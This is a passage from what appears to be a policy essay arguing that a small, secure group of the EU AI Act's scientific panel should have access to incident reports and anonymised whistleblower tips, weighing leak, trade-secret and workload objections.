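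The risk of leaks is a serious objection. A report is harder to keep confidential among sixty people, most of them at universities, than in one office. A leaked report could reveal a weakness that attackers can still use, and developers would probably write less candidly if they expected leaks. Every extra reader also increases the chance that someone recognises a whistleblower.

Wider access could also lead companies to make more trade-secret claims, and such claims already make the Act harder to enforce, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A developer may also complain that panel members formed a view of it from documents it never saw. But the developer can still defend itself before any fine. An alert cannot impose one, and the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

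Workload is a weaker objection, at least for incident reports, because so few companies build the most capable models that a small group of members could read every report. But tips could be far more numerous and much less reliable, and members with other jobs shouldn't have to sort through them all.

A group of perhaps five panel members, with proper security and pay, should have a right to read every incident report as it arrives, and to tell the other members when they see grounds for an alert. The AI Office should give the same group regular summaries of whistleblowers' tips without identifying details, and the original documents only if the source agrees. The Office could start sharing reports this way without a change to the Act, since Article 78 doesn't forbid it. But the Office could end a voluntary arrangement as soon as the panel became inconvenient, so the Commission should put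 the right of access into the panel's regulation.
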